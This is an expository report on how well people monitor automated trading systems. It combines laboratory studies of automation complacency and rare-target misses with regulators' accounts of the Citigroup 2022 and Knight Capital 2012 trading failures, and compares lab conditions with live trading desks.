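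Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested whether people get worse at monitoring automation over time. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated engine display. Another only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple visual watching task. When the automation failed once in a 30-minute session, more people noticed if it failed in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This was true of both the group with three tasks and the group with the simple task.

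The 1993 experiment makes people with only one task look more reliable, but its failures came every few minutes. When there was only one failure to find, performance declined even on a simple task. A firm that relieves its supervisors of all other duties can expect them to do better, but not to stay at their best for a full trading day, which on the London Stock Exchange means a main session of eight and a half hours.

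People are also more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage, for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Unlike complacency, this low-prevalence effect doesn't require automation. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to answer "nothing there" more readily.

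Some of those misses may have been hasty keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that people missed few rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer. In the same year, however, Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted despite such corrections in a more realistic luggage search. The closest parallel on a trading desk is probably a risk officer who reads through hundreds of alerts or order records, very few of which contain real faults. The officer may well have a fault on the screen and move on to the next record.

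### When checking rarely makes sense

A trader who checks an agent once an hour may be doing the right thing, because every check takes time from other work and will rarely find a problem if the agent rarely fails. Moray and Inagaki made this point in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency because even a person who checks at the best possible rate will be looking elsewhere some of the time.

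In the gauge experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds and never misread them would catch only half of the faults, even if checking that often was the best use of their time. To judge whether people were complacent, an investigator therefore has to know how often they should have checked. Yet Merritt and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that researchers have often measured complacency simply by whether people missed an error or were slow to find it.

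A simple model gives the optimal rate. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *f* the average number of faults per hour and *L* the loss per hour while a fault continues. If the trader checks every *T* hours and each check reveals any fault, a fault runs for *T*/2 hours on average before the trader finds it. The total cost per hour is then

*c*/*T* + *f* × *L* × *T*/2.

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of finding faults late. Checking more often raises the first and lowers the second, and the total is lowest when the two are equal:

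*T* = √(2*c* / (*f* × *L*)).

Suppose a check costs €5 of the trader's time and an undetected fault loses €100,000 an hour. If the agent develops a fault once every 100 hours, the trader should check every six minutes. If it develops one every 10,000 hours, the best interval is an hour. Checking hourly would therefore be complacent only with the less reliable agent. The other agent is a hundred times as reliable, but this justifies only a tenfold reduction in how often the trader checks it.

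Even optimal checking can allow large losses. With hourly checks, the average fault runs for half an hour and loses €50,000. If the firm could not absorb such a loss, it would need an automatic limit, because more conscientious checking at the same rate would not prevent it.

Nobody knows the true fault rate of a very reliable agent. Suppose the agent has run for 2,000 hours, about a year of trading, without a fault. By a standard statistical rule, the trader can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is at most three per 2,000 hours. At that upper limit, the best interval between checks would be about 15 minutes. A year without faults is therefore not enough for a cautious firm to justify hourly checks, though the trader may feel it is more than enough.

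Rational checking does not fully explain the laboratory results. In the 1992 experiment, people whose automation alternated in reliability caught many more faults than people whose automation had constant reliability, and their steering and fuel management were no worse. The constant group could apparently have checked more with little harm to their other tasks. People facing seven failures every ten minutes did no better than those facing two, although under the model they should have checked nearly twice as often. In Skitka's first experiment, people without the aid watched every instrument themselves, yet their steering did not differ significantly from that of people with the aid.

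But the objection still has some merit. The researchers in the 1992 study told participants to focus on the other tasks and did not say how much a missed fault would count against them, so nobody can calculate exactly how often those participants should have checked for faults. Some of their misses may have been a reasonable response to the instructions.

### Later tests and AI

The 1997 experiment with the central gauges also replicated, on a small scale, the finding that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues provides wider support. It found that when automation took over more of a task, people's workload fell and their routine performance improved, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when the automation failed.

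*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports a test of the plausible idea that reliable automation bores people and their minds then wander, using 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory. Mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability, though it did affect how engaged people were in the task. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The result also leaves open whether reliable automation leads people to turn their attention to other work, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model proposes, because a trader who stops monitoring to take a phone call may be concentrating hard on the call rather than mind wandering.

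AI systems can fail in ways that the gauges did not. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's performance can drift over time and that its outputs are probabilistic and hard to interpret. They say that whether people catch its errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseers are, and whether the available interventions work. Their paper presents a framework rather than an experiment, and they consider the conditions for effective oversight of AI still unsettled.

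Gradual drift is particularly hard for a human monitor to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid whose reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points. The reanalysis defines a detection threshold as the loss of reliability at which a person has a 50% chance of reporting a failure within a given number of trials. A firm could use the same measure to find out how much an agent's reliability must fall before a supervisor has an even chance of noticing by midday.

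Small drops in an aid's reliability are hard to notice because the number of errors also varies by chance. If reliability falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 20 decisions rises from two to three. But an aid that is still 90% reliable will make three or more errors in 20 decisions about a third of the time, so a third error is weak evidence of a decline. Over 100 decisions, the expected number rises from 10 to 15, and a 90% reliable aid would make 15 or more errors only about 7% of the time. To recognise the change, the monitor would have to spot nearly every error and keep an accurate count across all 100 decisions, probably while doing something else.

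## Two monitoring failures on live trading desks

In the experiments, researchers chose the faults and counted the ones people missed, but nobody keeps such a count on a trading desk. The closest substitute is a regulator's investigation of an expensive failure, which can establish what the screens showed and who was supposed to be watching.

Regulators investigated Citigroup after it mistakenly sold US$1.4 billion of European shares in 2022, and Knight Capital after it sent faulty orders for 45 minutes in 2012 and lost more than US$460 million. Both firms settled, Knight without admitting or denying the findings, so the facts below are the regulators' account and were not tested at a contested hearing.

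### Citigroup: how US$58 million became US$444 billion

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the incident at Citigroup's London broker-dealer. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the financial soundness of large investment firms, also describes four years of earlier problems. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million, partly for breaches of their rules on algorithmic trading.

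2 May 2022 was a public holiday in the UK, but exchanges across continental Europe were open. Citigroup had received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The trade would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices. A trader on its Delta 1 desk, which deals in products that closely follow share prices, therefore set out to sell US$58 million of European shares as a first hedge.

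A spreadsheet tool that the trader could have used to build the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order management system. The system had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about US$7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders with a total notional value of US$444 billion, over 7,600 times the intended amount.

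| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The Algorithmic Service Desk, which normally monitors internal desks' orders, hands over to the Electronic Execution desk |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings. The trader overrides those that allow it, then confirms the remaining orders, worth US$196 billion |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The trading system raises 284 alerts about oversized orders, and the covering desk does not escalate them |
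| Within the next five minutes | An index of European shares outside the UK falls to just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position on a risk display |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders, after Citigroup has sold US$1.4 billion of shares |
| 09:31 | The independent monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About four hours later | The independent team, having had no reply, follows up |

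### What the trader saw before the orders went out

The trader did check the size of the basket, using a field on the order screen that normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed had failed, so the system used minus one as the price, and the field showed the mistyped number of units as minus 58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

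The pop-up then showed 18 of its 711 warnings at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through another 39 screens. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling. The trader overrode the soft warnings. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth US$248 billion, and the other 291 went forward.

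Most of the warnings concerned individual shares, so a mistake that affected the whole basket produced a list hundreds of lines long. The most useful warning would have been the soft block on the basket's total value, which Citigroup had set at US$100 million. That warning was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no total because the system lacked the market data to calculate one. The failed feed had therefore made the value that the trader checked look right and removed the total that should have shown it was wrong.

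Traders on this desk had reason to regard such pop-ups as routine. In November 2020, a Delta 1 trader closed a warning from the same order system and sent out a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader told Citigroup that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, the firm's internal auditors had reported that managers of its cash equities business in the region were not checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Traders have little reason to read a warning in full if they often override such warnings without harm and their managers never ask about it.

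It is harder to explain why the trader passed the last check, a second pop-up that asked for final confirmation and showed the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about US$196 billion. The total was correct, and the trader did not have to scroll through hundreds of warnings to find it. The FCA records that the trader clicked "OK" but does not say whether the trader read the total or, if so, misjudged its size.

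### What the monitoring desks saw

The orders went to Citigroup's electronic trading system, which rejected seven of them because of missing data and closed markets. The remaining 284 orders, worth US$189 billion, went to a trading agent that split each one into smaller orders to sell over the rest of the day. The agent worked as designed. Citigroup sold only US$1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders, mainly because the agent sold gradually.

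All 284 orders exceeded US$25 million, so each produced an alert as it entered the system. The alerts appeared within six seconds on a monitoring screen for the Algorithmic Service Desk to check, but they did not stop the orders.

Nobody from that desk was at work. It was short of staff, and one post had been vacant for a year despite Citigroup's efforts to fill it. Because of scheduled leave that morning, it had handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk eight minutes before the alerts appeared. The Electronic Execution desk mainly handled orders from external clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from Citigroup's own desks. The FCA describes this cover arrangement as a "general understanding".

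The alerts were easy to interpret when seen together. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the screen showed all 284 came from one desk and one trader. A phone call would have been enough, since the trader could have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup sold an average of about US$100 million of shares a minute until the cancellation. If it sold at a steady pace, which it may not have done, cancelling at 09:00 would have prevented about three-quarters of the sales.

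As the agent sold, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth US$163 billion. The covering desk did not report the large number of suspensions either. The other 42 orders, worth US$24.6 billion, could still trade until the trader cancelled them.

The staff on the covering desk had noticed that the market was falling. They telephoned other Citigroup trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, while also answering clients' questions about it. The Citigroup order causing the fall was on the monitoring screen they had taken over that morning, but they did not initially connect the two. A senior manager told them of the firm's part in the fall after the trader had cancelled the order.

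In the flight simulator experiments, the workload from the second task stayed about the same whether or not the automation failed. At Citigroup, the fault created extra work for the people covering the monitoring, because as the agent sold more shares, prices fell further and clients had more reason to call. A desk could therefore have enough staff for an ordinary morning but too little attention available for monitoring in the minutes when a fault was moving the market.

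The Electronic Execution desk had missed a rejected order before. In May 2018, Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. It did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. Citigroup had bought two million shares without selling any, and lost US$2.7 million. The monitoring tool then did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, and staff worked through the alerts in sequence.

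### The independent team and its filter

A separate team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, also monitored for disorderly trading in real time. Citigroup had set it up in 2018 in response to the regulatory requirement for independent monitoring. The team's system received only some of the trading systems' alerts, and that morning it filtered out all but eight alerts of one kind. As a result, the team's escalation missed most of the value of the erroneous orders.

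The regulators are inconsistent about which kind of alert was filtered. The FCA mostly describes the filtered alerts as "information alerts", the type that appeared for each oversized order. In one passage, it calls them "message rate suspension alerts", which appear when the system suspends an order for sending messages too quickly. The Prudential Regulation Authority usually gives this second description and reports that 226 of 234 such alerts were filtered, but it also refers once to information alerts.

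The eight alerts that the team did not miss were probably suspension alerts, because there were 234 of those and both regulators agree that the team missed 226. The type of alert affects how early the team could have acted. All the information alerts had appeared by 08:56:46, before the agent had sold much. Suspension alerts appeared while the orders were trading, and neither regulator gives their times.

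The filter explains only part of the delay. Eight alerts got through, but the team did not email the covering desk until 09:31, more than half an hour after the selling began and 20 minutes after it had stopped. It then waited four hours for a reply before trying again. The email also went to the desk that had failed to escalate the first set of alerts, so if the trader had not found the error, the independent check would have depended on the same busy people as the first one.

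The exchanges had trouble reaching anyone at Citigroup. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, a republished statement from the exchange, says that the Danish, Finnish and Swedish indices fell by roughly 6.5%, 7% and 8%, and that Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges identified Citigroup as the largest seller. They tried to contact the bank's registered head of trading, who no longer held that position. After several calls and messages to different people, Nasdaq got an explanation at 10:09 London time. Citigroup argued that only one of its five registered contacts was wrong, but the exchange's disciplinary committee still counted the error as a breach.

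This monitoring also covered the algorithmic trading of the group's German firm, which had outsourced the task to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). BaFin, the German regulator, announced in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) that it had fined the firm €12.975 million over the incident. One temporary handover in London on the morning of the incident could therefore weaken the protection of both companies.

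### How the trader found the mistake

At 09:07, the trader opened a risk display for a different reason, to check that a junior colleague had correctly recorded a placeholder for the client's trade. The trader expected the display to show that Citigroup had a long position of about US$1.075 billion in shares. Instead, it showed a short position of US$800 million, mainly in European shares, that was growing rapidly.

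This time the wrong number did not match what the trader expected, and it kept changing. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and cancelled the basket at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Citigroup lost US$48 million.

The trader's discovery gives some support to the rule that both the person in charge of an algorithm and an independent colleague must monitor it. But the discovery owed a good deal to luck, because the trader made it while checking a colleague's bookkeeping entry. If that entry had not needed checking, the agent might have kept selling for longer.

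### Limits that needed nobody to notice

Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was US$4 billion. The London desk had no such block. The FCA says one would have kept all of the orders from leaving the order system, whatever the trader clicked. Citigroup added a US$4 billion block in London on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident.

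The desk also had no hard block on orders that were too large relative to a stock's average daily volume. Citigroup blocked orders above 95% of that volume if they went directly to exchanges, but not if they went through its trading agents. The FCA found that this limit would have stopped every order in the basket. A hard block on the value of a single order did apply, but its limit of US$2 billion let most of the orders through. Citigroup cut that limit to US$250 million three days later.

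Another limit in the trading system suspended an order if the share's price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, the Electronic Execution desk raised the permitted move from 5% to 15% because the start of the COVID pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the incident, 26 months later. It suspended only eight orders on the day of the incident, worth US$2.4 billion. The 5% limit would also have suspended an order for a share that fell by 8% that morning.

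The Prudential Regulation Authority says the old 5% limit would have significantly reduced the size of the erroneous trade, although neither regulator estimates by how much. Citigroup restored the limit on 5 May according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, or 6 May according to the FCA.

Missing limits are easy to identify in hindsight, and Nasdaq Helsinki's disciplinary committee accepted Citigroup's argument that improving its controls afterwards did not by itself prove the old ones were inadequate. The New York block is better evidence that they were, because Citigroup had recognised the need for it nine years earlier. This history also makes the London traders' failure to notice the error seem less decisive, because a firm that leaves out a limit it already uses elsewhere is relying on every trader to read every confirmation correctly.

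### Knight Capital: an old program on one server

Knight Capital's US brokerage business handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure to the software that split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. From 27 July, it installed new code in stages on the software's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work.

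The eighth server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. While in use, Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. Any order that now reached Power Peg would therefore produce child orders without end, the same fault as in the pension fund example, where an agent fails to track its purchases.

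The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. in New York, when some early orders caused a Knight system to start sending automated emails that named the order software and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff. The SEC says that Knight had not designed them as alerts, that staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and that nobody acted on them.

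Anyone who opened one of these emails would have had to know that Power Peg was a discontinued function and should not have appeared in an error message that morning. The SEC still concluded that a procedure for including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the incident. A simple second check of the servers could also have prevented it.

### Forty-five minutes after the opening

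When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded these orders as complete but did not pass the information on.

Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The firm ended up owning US$3.5 billion of some stocks and having sold short US$3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

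When the market opened, Knight's senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a limit of US$2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times that size.

The staff were using Knight's main risk tool, which displayed positions after the trades had happened. It could not block orders, and it raised no alerts about the firm's financial exposure. It also did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them to know when Knight had exceeded one. When trading was heavy, the tool lagged and gave inaccurate reports. The account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell quickly where the new ones were coming from.

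Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the software was still sending orders. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

The attempted repair removed the new code and restored the old behaviour, which was the fault. It was a reasonable attempt, because the new code had gone live that morning and removing a new program usually restores the old behaviour safely. The team needed to disconnect the software before diagnosing it, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The eventual loss averaged more than US$10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

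Like Citigroup, Knight already had a stronger control elsewhere in the firm. One of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit and loss limits. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly US$7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight's settlement with the regulator over the 2012 incident included a US$12 million penalty (SEC 2013).

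### Sorting the causes

The regulators' findings fall into five groups, though several failures would fit more than one.

| Cause | Citigroup | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or loose limits | No hard block on the basket's total value, and a price-move limit left at 15% | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders, and no check of child orders against the parent order |
| Poor displays | 711 warnings in one list, a false value from a failed feed | A risk tool without alerts or visible limits, and one account for positions from several sources |
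| Filtering | The independent team's system passed on only eight alerts of one kind | No equivalent filter, but 97 error emails outside the monitoring process |
| Staffing and procedures | A vacant post, scheduled leave and cover by a desk with other duties | No second check of the installation and no procedure for serious incidents |
| Attention | The trader confirmed US$196 billion, and the covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts | Staff generally did not review the emails |

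Automatic limits deserve the most weight. A block on the basket's value would have prevented the Citigroup incident even with the same trader, pop-up and covering desk. At Knight, a control that compared child orders with their parent orders could have stopped the excess trades before anyone understood their source. Better displays and more staff would have made an early response more likely, but the outcome would still have depended on what people did.

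Attention is the hardest cause to establish, because neither inquiry measured it. The regulators do not report where people were looking, when they opened a particular alert, or how many similar alerts they received on a normal day. Automation bias in these incidents is therefore inferred from people's actions.

The trader relied on the false value even though correct figures were available on the same screen, which looks like a commission error. But the trader was also expecting to see 58 million, and people can overlook an error that confirms their expectations whether it comes from a computer or a colleague. Overriding the soft warnings and clicking the final confirmation could each have resulted from complacency, haste, or a habit learned from too many unhelpful pop-ups.

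The covering desk's conduct fits the laboratory finding that people miss more when other tasks compete for their attention. The experiments in which the aid gave no warning fit less well, because Citigroup's system raised 284 alerts. Perhaps nobody looked at the screen, or somebody saw the alerts but thought large orders were normal or assumed the trader already knew.

An earlier Citigroup failure more closely resembles the experiments on missing alerts. In January 2021, a software change accidentally disabled a control against duplicate orders. That May, the firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one share, and more than a million in all. Monitoring staff missed the problem because the disabled control also generated the alerts they would have received, and it was the exchange that spotted it. But the Prudential Regulation Authority does not say whether staff could have found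 the fault by checking another display.

Inattention may well explain why staff at Knight didn't act on the emails, although they had no instruction to treat them as alerts. It explains much less of what happened after the market opened, when senior staff were watching the right account from the start but Knight kept sending faulty orders for 45 minutes.

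## How far laboratory findings hold in live markets

Participants in monitoring experiments missed many failures, and so did experienced staff at Citigroup and Knight. A desk head cannot tell from this what share of faults a supervisor will miss on a normal trading day. A trading desk differs from a laboratory in at least seven ways, some of which should make monitoring easier. None of the studies in this section measured how many faults working supervisors notice in live trading agents, so the evidence on each difference is indirect.

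### A more realistic experiment can give a different answer

Experiments with human and robot traders show how much one artificial condition, the timing of orders, can matter. Many follow a method that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each participant receives either an item to sell or money to buy one, with a private limit price, and tries to make a deal within a "trading day" of five to ten minutes. In the early contests between people and robots, all the orders arrived at once, and the robots did better.

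Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the UK government, includes new experiments in which orders arrived gradually. In these experiments, the robots no longer clearly outperformed human traders. This may be because a market in which every order arrives at the start offers many deals at once, which rewards speed. The researchers also slowed the robots to roughly human speed. The market then seemed to behave differently, but the researchers had too little data to be confident.

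Cartlidge and Cliff, who co-wrote the review, later found in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (2018) that results can change dramatically depending on whether participants take turns or act whenever they like. They recommend the second design, which is more realistic, wherever possible.

These experiments measured trading performance rather than fault detection. The gauge experiments also had artificial conditions, and changing any of them could raise or lower the detection rate.

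| Difference | In the laboratory | On a trading desk | Likely effect on live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault frequency | Often several failures in ten minutes | Possibly months between one agent's faults | Worse |
| Length of watch | Often between half an hour and two hours | A full trading day | Worse, unless breaks or varied work help |
| Expertise | Often students, trained shortly beforehand | Professionals who know the market | Better at recognising a fault, but not necessarily at looking for one |
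| Money at stake | Little or none | Bonuses, clients' money and the firm's capital | Uncertain |
| Colleagues | Usually none | Risk officers, back-office staff and other traders | Better, if the error can wait |
| Market speed | Seconds in which to notice a fault | Anything from milliseconds to hours | Worse with the fastest agents |
| Hidden signals | A pointer leaves its mark | Faults mix with ordinary market movements | Worse |

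### What the 1% error rate counts

Of the differences between the gauge experiments and live markets, fault frequency has the effect whose direction is clearest. Faults are rarer in live markets, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Other things being equal, live supervisors should therefore miss a larger share of faults than people in the experiments did.

It is harder to say how rare errors are on a real trading floor. The usual figure, 1% of trades, comes from *Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016). Leaver and Reader studied an energy trading firm that booked about 37,500 transactions a year. From January 2013 to January 2015, its staff could report incidents voluntarily and anonymously on a web form. The researchers collected about 750 usable reports, which they put at 1.08% of the firm's transactions.

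An incident was any event that caused, or could have caused, a loss or an unwanted exposure. For example, a trader might enter the price in the volume field, or two colleagues might record the same deal twice. In 70% of the incidents, the firm's controls caught the error and the staff corrected it. The remaining 30%, about 225 incidents, amounted to roughly 0.3% of transactions.

The 1% figure is therefore the number of reports divided by the number of transactions. It does not measure the share of trades that lost money or the rate at which trading agents malfunction. Leaver and Reader give no separate figure for algorithmic trades. The 1% figure also cannot sensibly apply to child orders. At that rate, an agent that splits one instruction into a thousand orders would produce ten incidents per instruction, and no firm would keep using it.

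A supervisor also needs to know how many faults to expect in a day. The 750 reports over about 500 trading days average one and a half a day for the whole floor. In the gauge experiments, a single person monitoring the most reliable automation faced two failures every ten minutes.

Leaver and Reader describe their rate as lower than in health care and higher than in aviation. The aviation comparison uses Boeing's accident statistics. An aircraft accident is much more serious than a mistyped price that a colleague corrects, so the comparison is weak evidence of which industry is more careful.

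### How colleagues catch mistakes

The researchers classified the incidents using categories adapted from aviation, the military and medicine. They first had 19 of the firm's trading staff classify 20 incidents. The staff largely agreed on the broad categories but much less on the finer ones. Leaver then classified all 750 incidents, and Reader independently classified half of them as a check.

Slips and lapses, such as typing an extra digit, contributed to 61% of incidents, problems with situation awareness to 51%, and problems with teamwork to 40%. Situation awareness covers paying attention, gathering and interpreting information, and thinking ahead. The percentages total more than 100 because an incident could have several causes.

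A slip with no other problem usually ended as a near miss. Failures were most often associated with a combination of poor situation awareness and poor teamwork. In 40 incidents, about 5% of the total, the firm's systems failed to detect something, for example by not sending a timely and accurate report of a breached limit. These cases are the closest in the data to the silent automation studied in the laboratory.

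In *Near misses in financial trading*, Leaver, Griffiths and Reader (2018) moved from studying the causes of errors to studying how they were caught, using 1,000 near misses from the same reporting system. They classified each near miss by its cause and by the skill or system that stopped it. Leaver's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Human Factors in Financial Trading* (2017), contains an earlier version of the study with fuller tables.

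| Category | Cause of the 750 incidents | Cause of the 1,000 near misses | What caught the 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | 61% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Situation awareness | 51% | 13% | 46% |
| Teamwork | 40% | 21% | 65% |
| Human-computer interface | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Leadership | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Decision-making | 3.6% | 1% | 1% |

Teamwork helped to catch 646 of the 1,000 near misses, and in 340 of those the researchers recorded "roles and responsibilities". In Leaver's examples, this often means that a colleague noticed the mistake during a routine check. Computer systems detected only 84 of the near misses. The gauge experiments left out help from colleagues, because each student worked alone at a flight simulator.

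Live monitoring is probably better than the laboratory results suggest, because colleagues can catch each other's errors. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but both members shared the same task and automated aid. A back-office clerk compares the trader's entry with a separate record, and a second person with different information has a better chance of noticing what the first one missed.

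The help also has to arrive in time, so the near-miss results apply best to errors that can still be corrected hours later and least to an agent that is trading quickly. A clerk who finds a mistyped price in the afternoon can often correct the record before it does any harm. Citigroup's agent sold US$1.4 billion of shares in about a quarter of an hour, so even a flawless check at the end of that day would not have prevented any of the sales.

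Leaver warns that firms can remove these checks without meaning to. A firm may automate the daily profit calculation, even though staff used to spot errors when they did it by hand, or it may move its risk staff to a different city from the traders. Either change might save money but make the firm less able to catch mistakes.

### The errors nobody reported

Staff can report only the errors that somebody notices. The true rate was about 2% if the 750 reports covered half of the firm's errors, and nearly 11% if they covered a tenth. Leaver and Reader call their figure conservative for this reason, but the reports don't show how far it falls below the true rate.

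The study also covered only near misses, in which somebody caught the error, so the 65% is the share of catches that involved teamwork, not the share of errors that teamwork catches. To estimate the second share, the researchers would also have needed data on the errors that colleagues looked at and missed, most of which would never have reached the reporting form.

The claim in Leaver's thesis summary that traders' skills averted 96% of errors reflects which reports she analysed more than how well the staff performed. Of the 1,042 reports she selected, 96% were near misses, but being a near miss was one of the things that made a report suitable for selection. In the 2016 paper, which drew on the same firm and an overlapping period, only 70% were near misses.

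People also choose which errors to admit. A poor judgement is harder to spot afterwards than a mistyped digit, and more embarrassing. Leaver and Reader suggest that this could help to explain why the reports contained so many slips and so few decision-making problems. Leaver worked at the firm and knew the trading floor well, but some staff may have been less candid with a colleague, even on an anonymous form.

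The categories themselves are not very reliable. When two people independently classified what had caught an error, their agreement was only moderate, at about 0.50 for teamwork and 0.55 for situation awareness, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The table's figures for situation awareness are also hard to reconcile. It was a cause of 51% of the incidents in the first study. Even if it had contributed to every failure, it must have contributed to about 30% of the near misses, yet the figure in the second study is 13%. Either the incidents or the way of classifying them had changed.

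The two studies overlap by a year and may share some incidents, so they should not count as two independent confirmations. The number of reports also can't show whether the firm was getting better or worse, because the researchers sent staff and managers monthly feedback, which may well have encouraged people to report more. If a desk's incident reports double, its staff may be making twice as many errors, or making the same number and reporting more of them.

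### Long days, experience and money

A supervisor on a trading desk watches for far longer than the participants in the gauge experiments did. If attention declines within half an hour, supervisors should perform worse in the last hour of the day than in the first. But a trader's day is varied, and a conversation or a walk to another desk may restore some attention, even though it also takes the trader away from the screen. The reporting form at Leaver's firm included the date and time of each error, but the two published analyses do not break the incidents down by hour. A firm with similar records could do this with little effort, but it would have to divide the errors in each hour by the trades in that hour, since a busy close will produce more of both.

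Professionals ought to recognise faults that students would not. For example, a trader who knows that an agent normally pauses during an auction will find it odd if the agent keeps sending orders. But this knowledge helps only if the trader is watching the agent, and the laboratory studies found complacency in experts as well as novices.

*Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing* reports that physiological activation in 55 traders at work was related to market movements and was lower in traders with more experience. Activation alone does not show whether a calm trader is a better monitor or a less attentive one. The study also found that different traders followed different market signals, so two experienced people watching the same market may notice different faults.

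Financial incentives could make traders monitor more or less closely than students in a laboratory. A trader who misses a fault may lose a bonus or a job, while a student who misses a signal in an experiment loses nothing of importance, so traders should have more reason to check. But traders also earn money by talking to clients and finding new trades, and they receive these rewards every day, while the penalty for a missed fault may never come.

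Profit can also make people less inclined to intervene. In a trading simulation reported in *Ecological interface design for financial trading* (2017), participants were more likely to hold their portfolio when the system was making a profit than when it was in a neutral state. Holding a profitable portfolio can be sensible, but a faulty agent can also make money for a while, and a supervisor who intervenes only after losses will find the fault late.

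### Faults that a market hides

Some market events are too fast for any supervisor to stop. Cartlidge and Cliff discuss an analysis by Johnson and colleagues, who found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They counted an event only if the price moved at least ten times in the same direction and by more than 0.8% in total. Such an event could be over before an alert appeared, even if the alert met the EU's five-second limit. Even a vigilant supervisor could deal only with the positions left behind.

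In experiments, Cartlidge and Cliff found that very fast agents tended to trade with one another, while people traded with people. A human trader in the same market would therefore learn less about the agents from his own trades and depend more on what the screens show.

Slower faults give a supervisor time to respond, but changes in the market can make them hard to spot. An agent that buys 20% of a share's trading volume when it should buy 10% is buying at the same rate as a correctly working agent would after news had doubled the volume. The supervisor has to compare the agent's purchases with the market's volume to tell the two apart.

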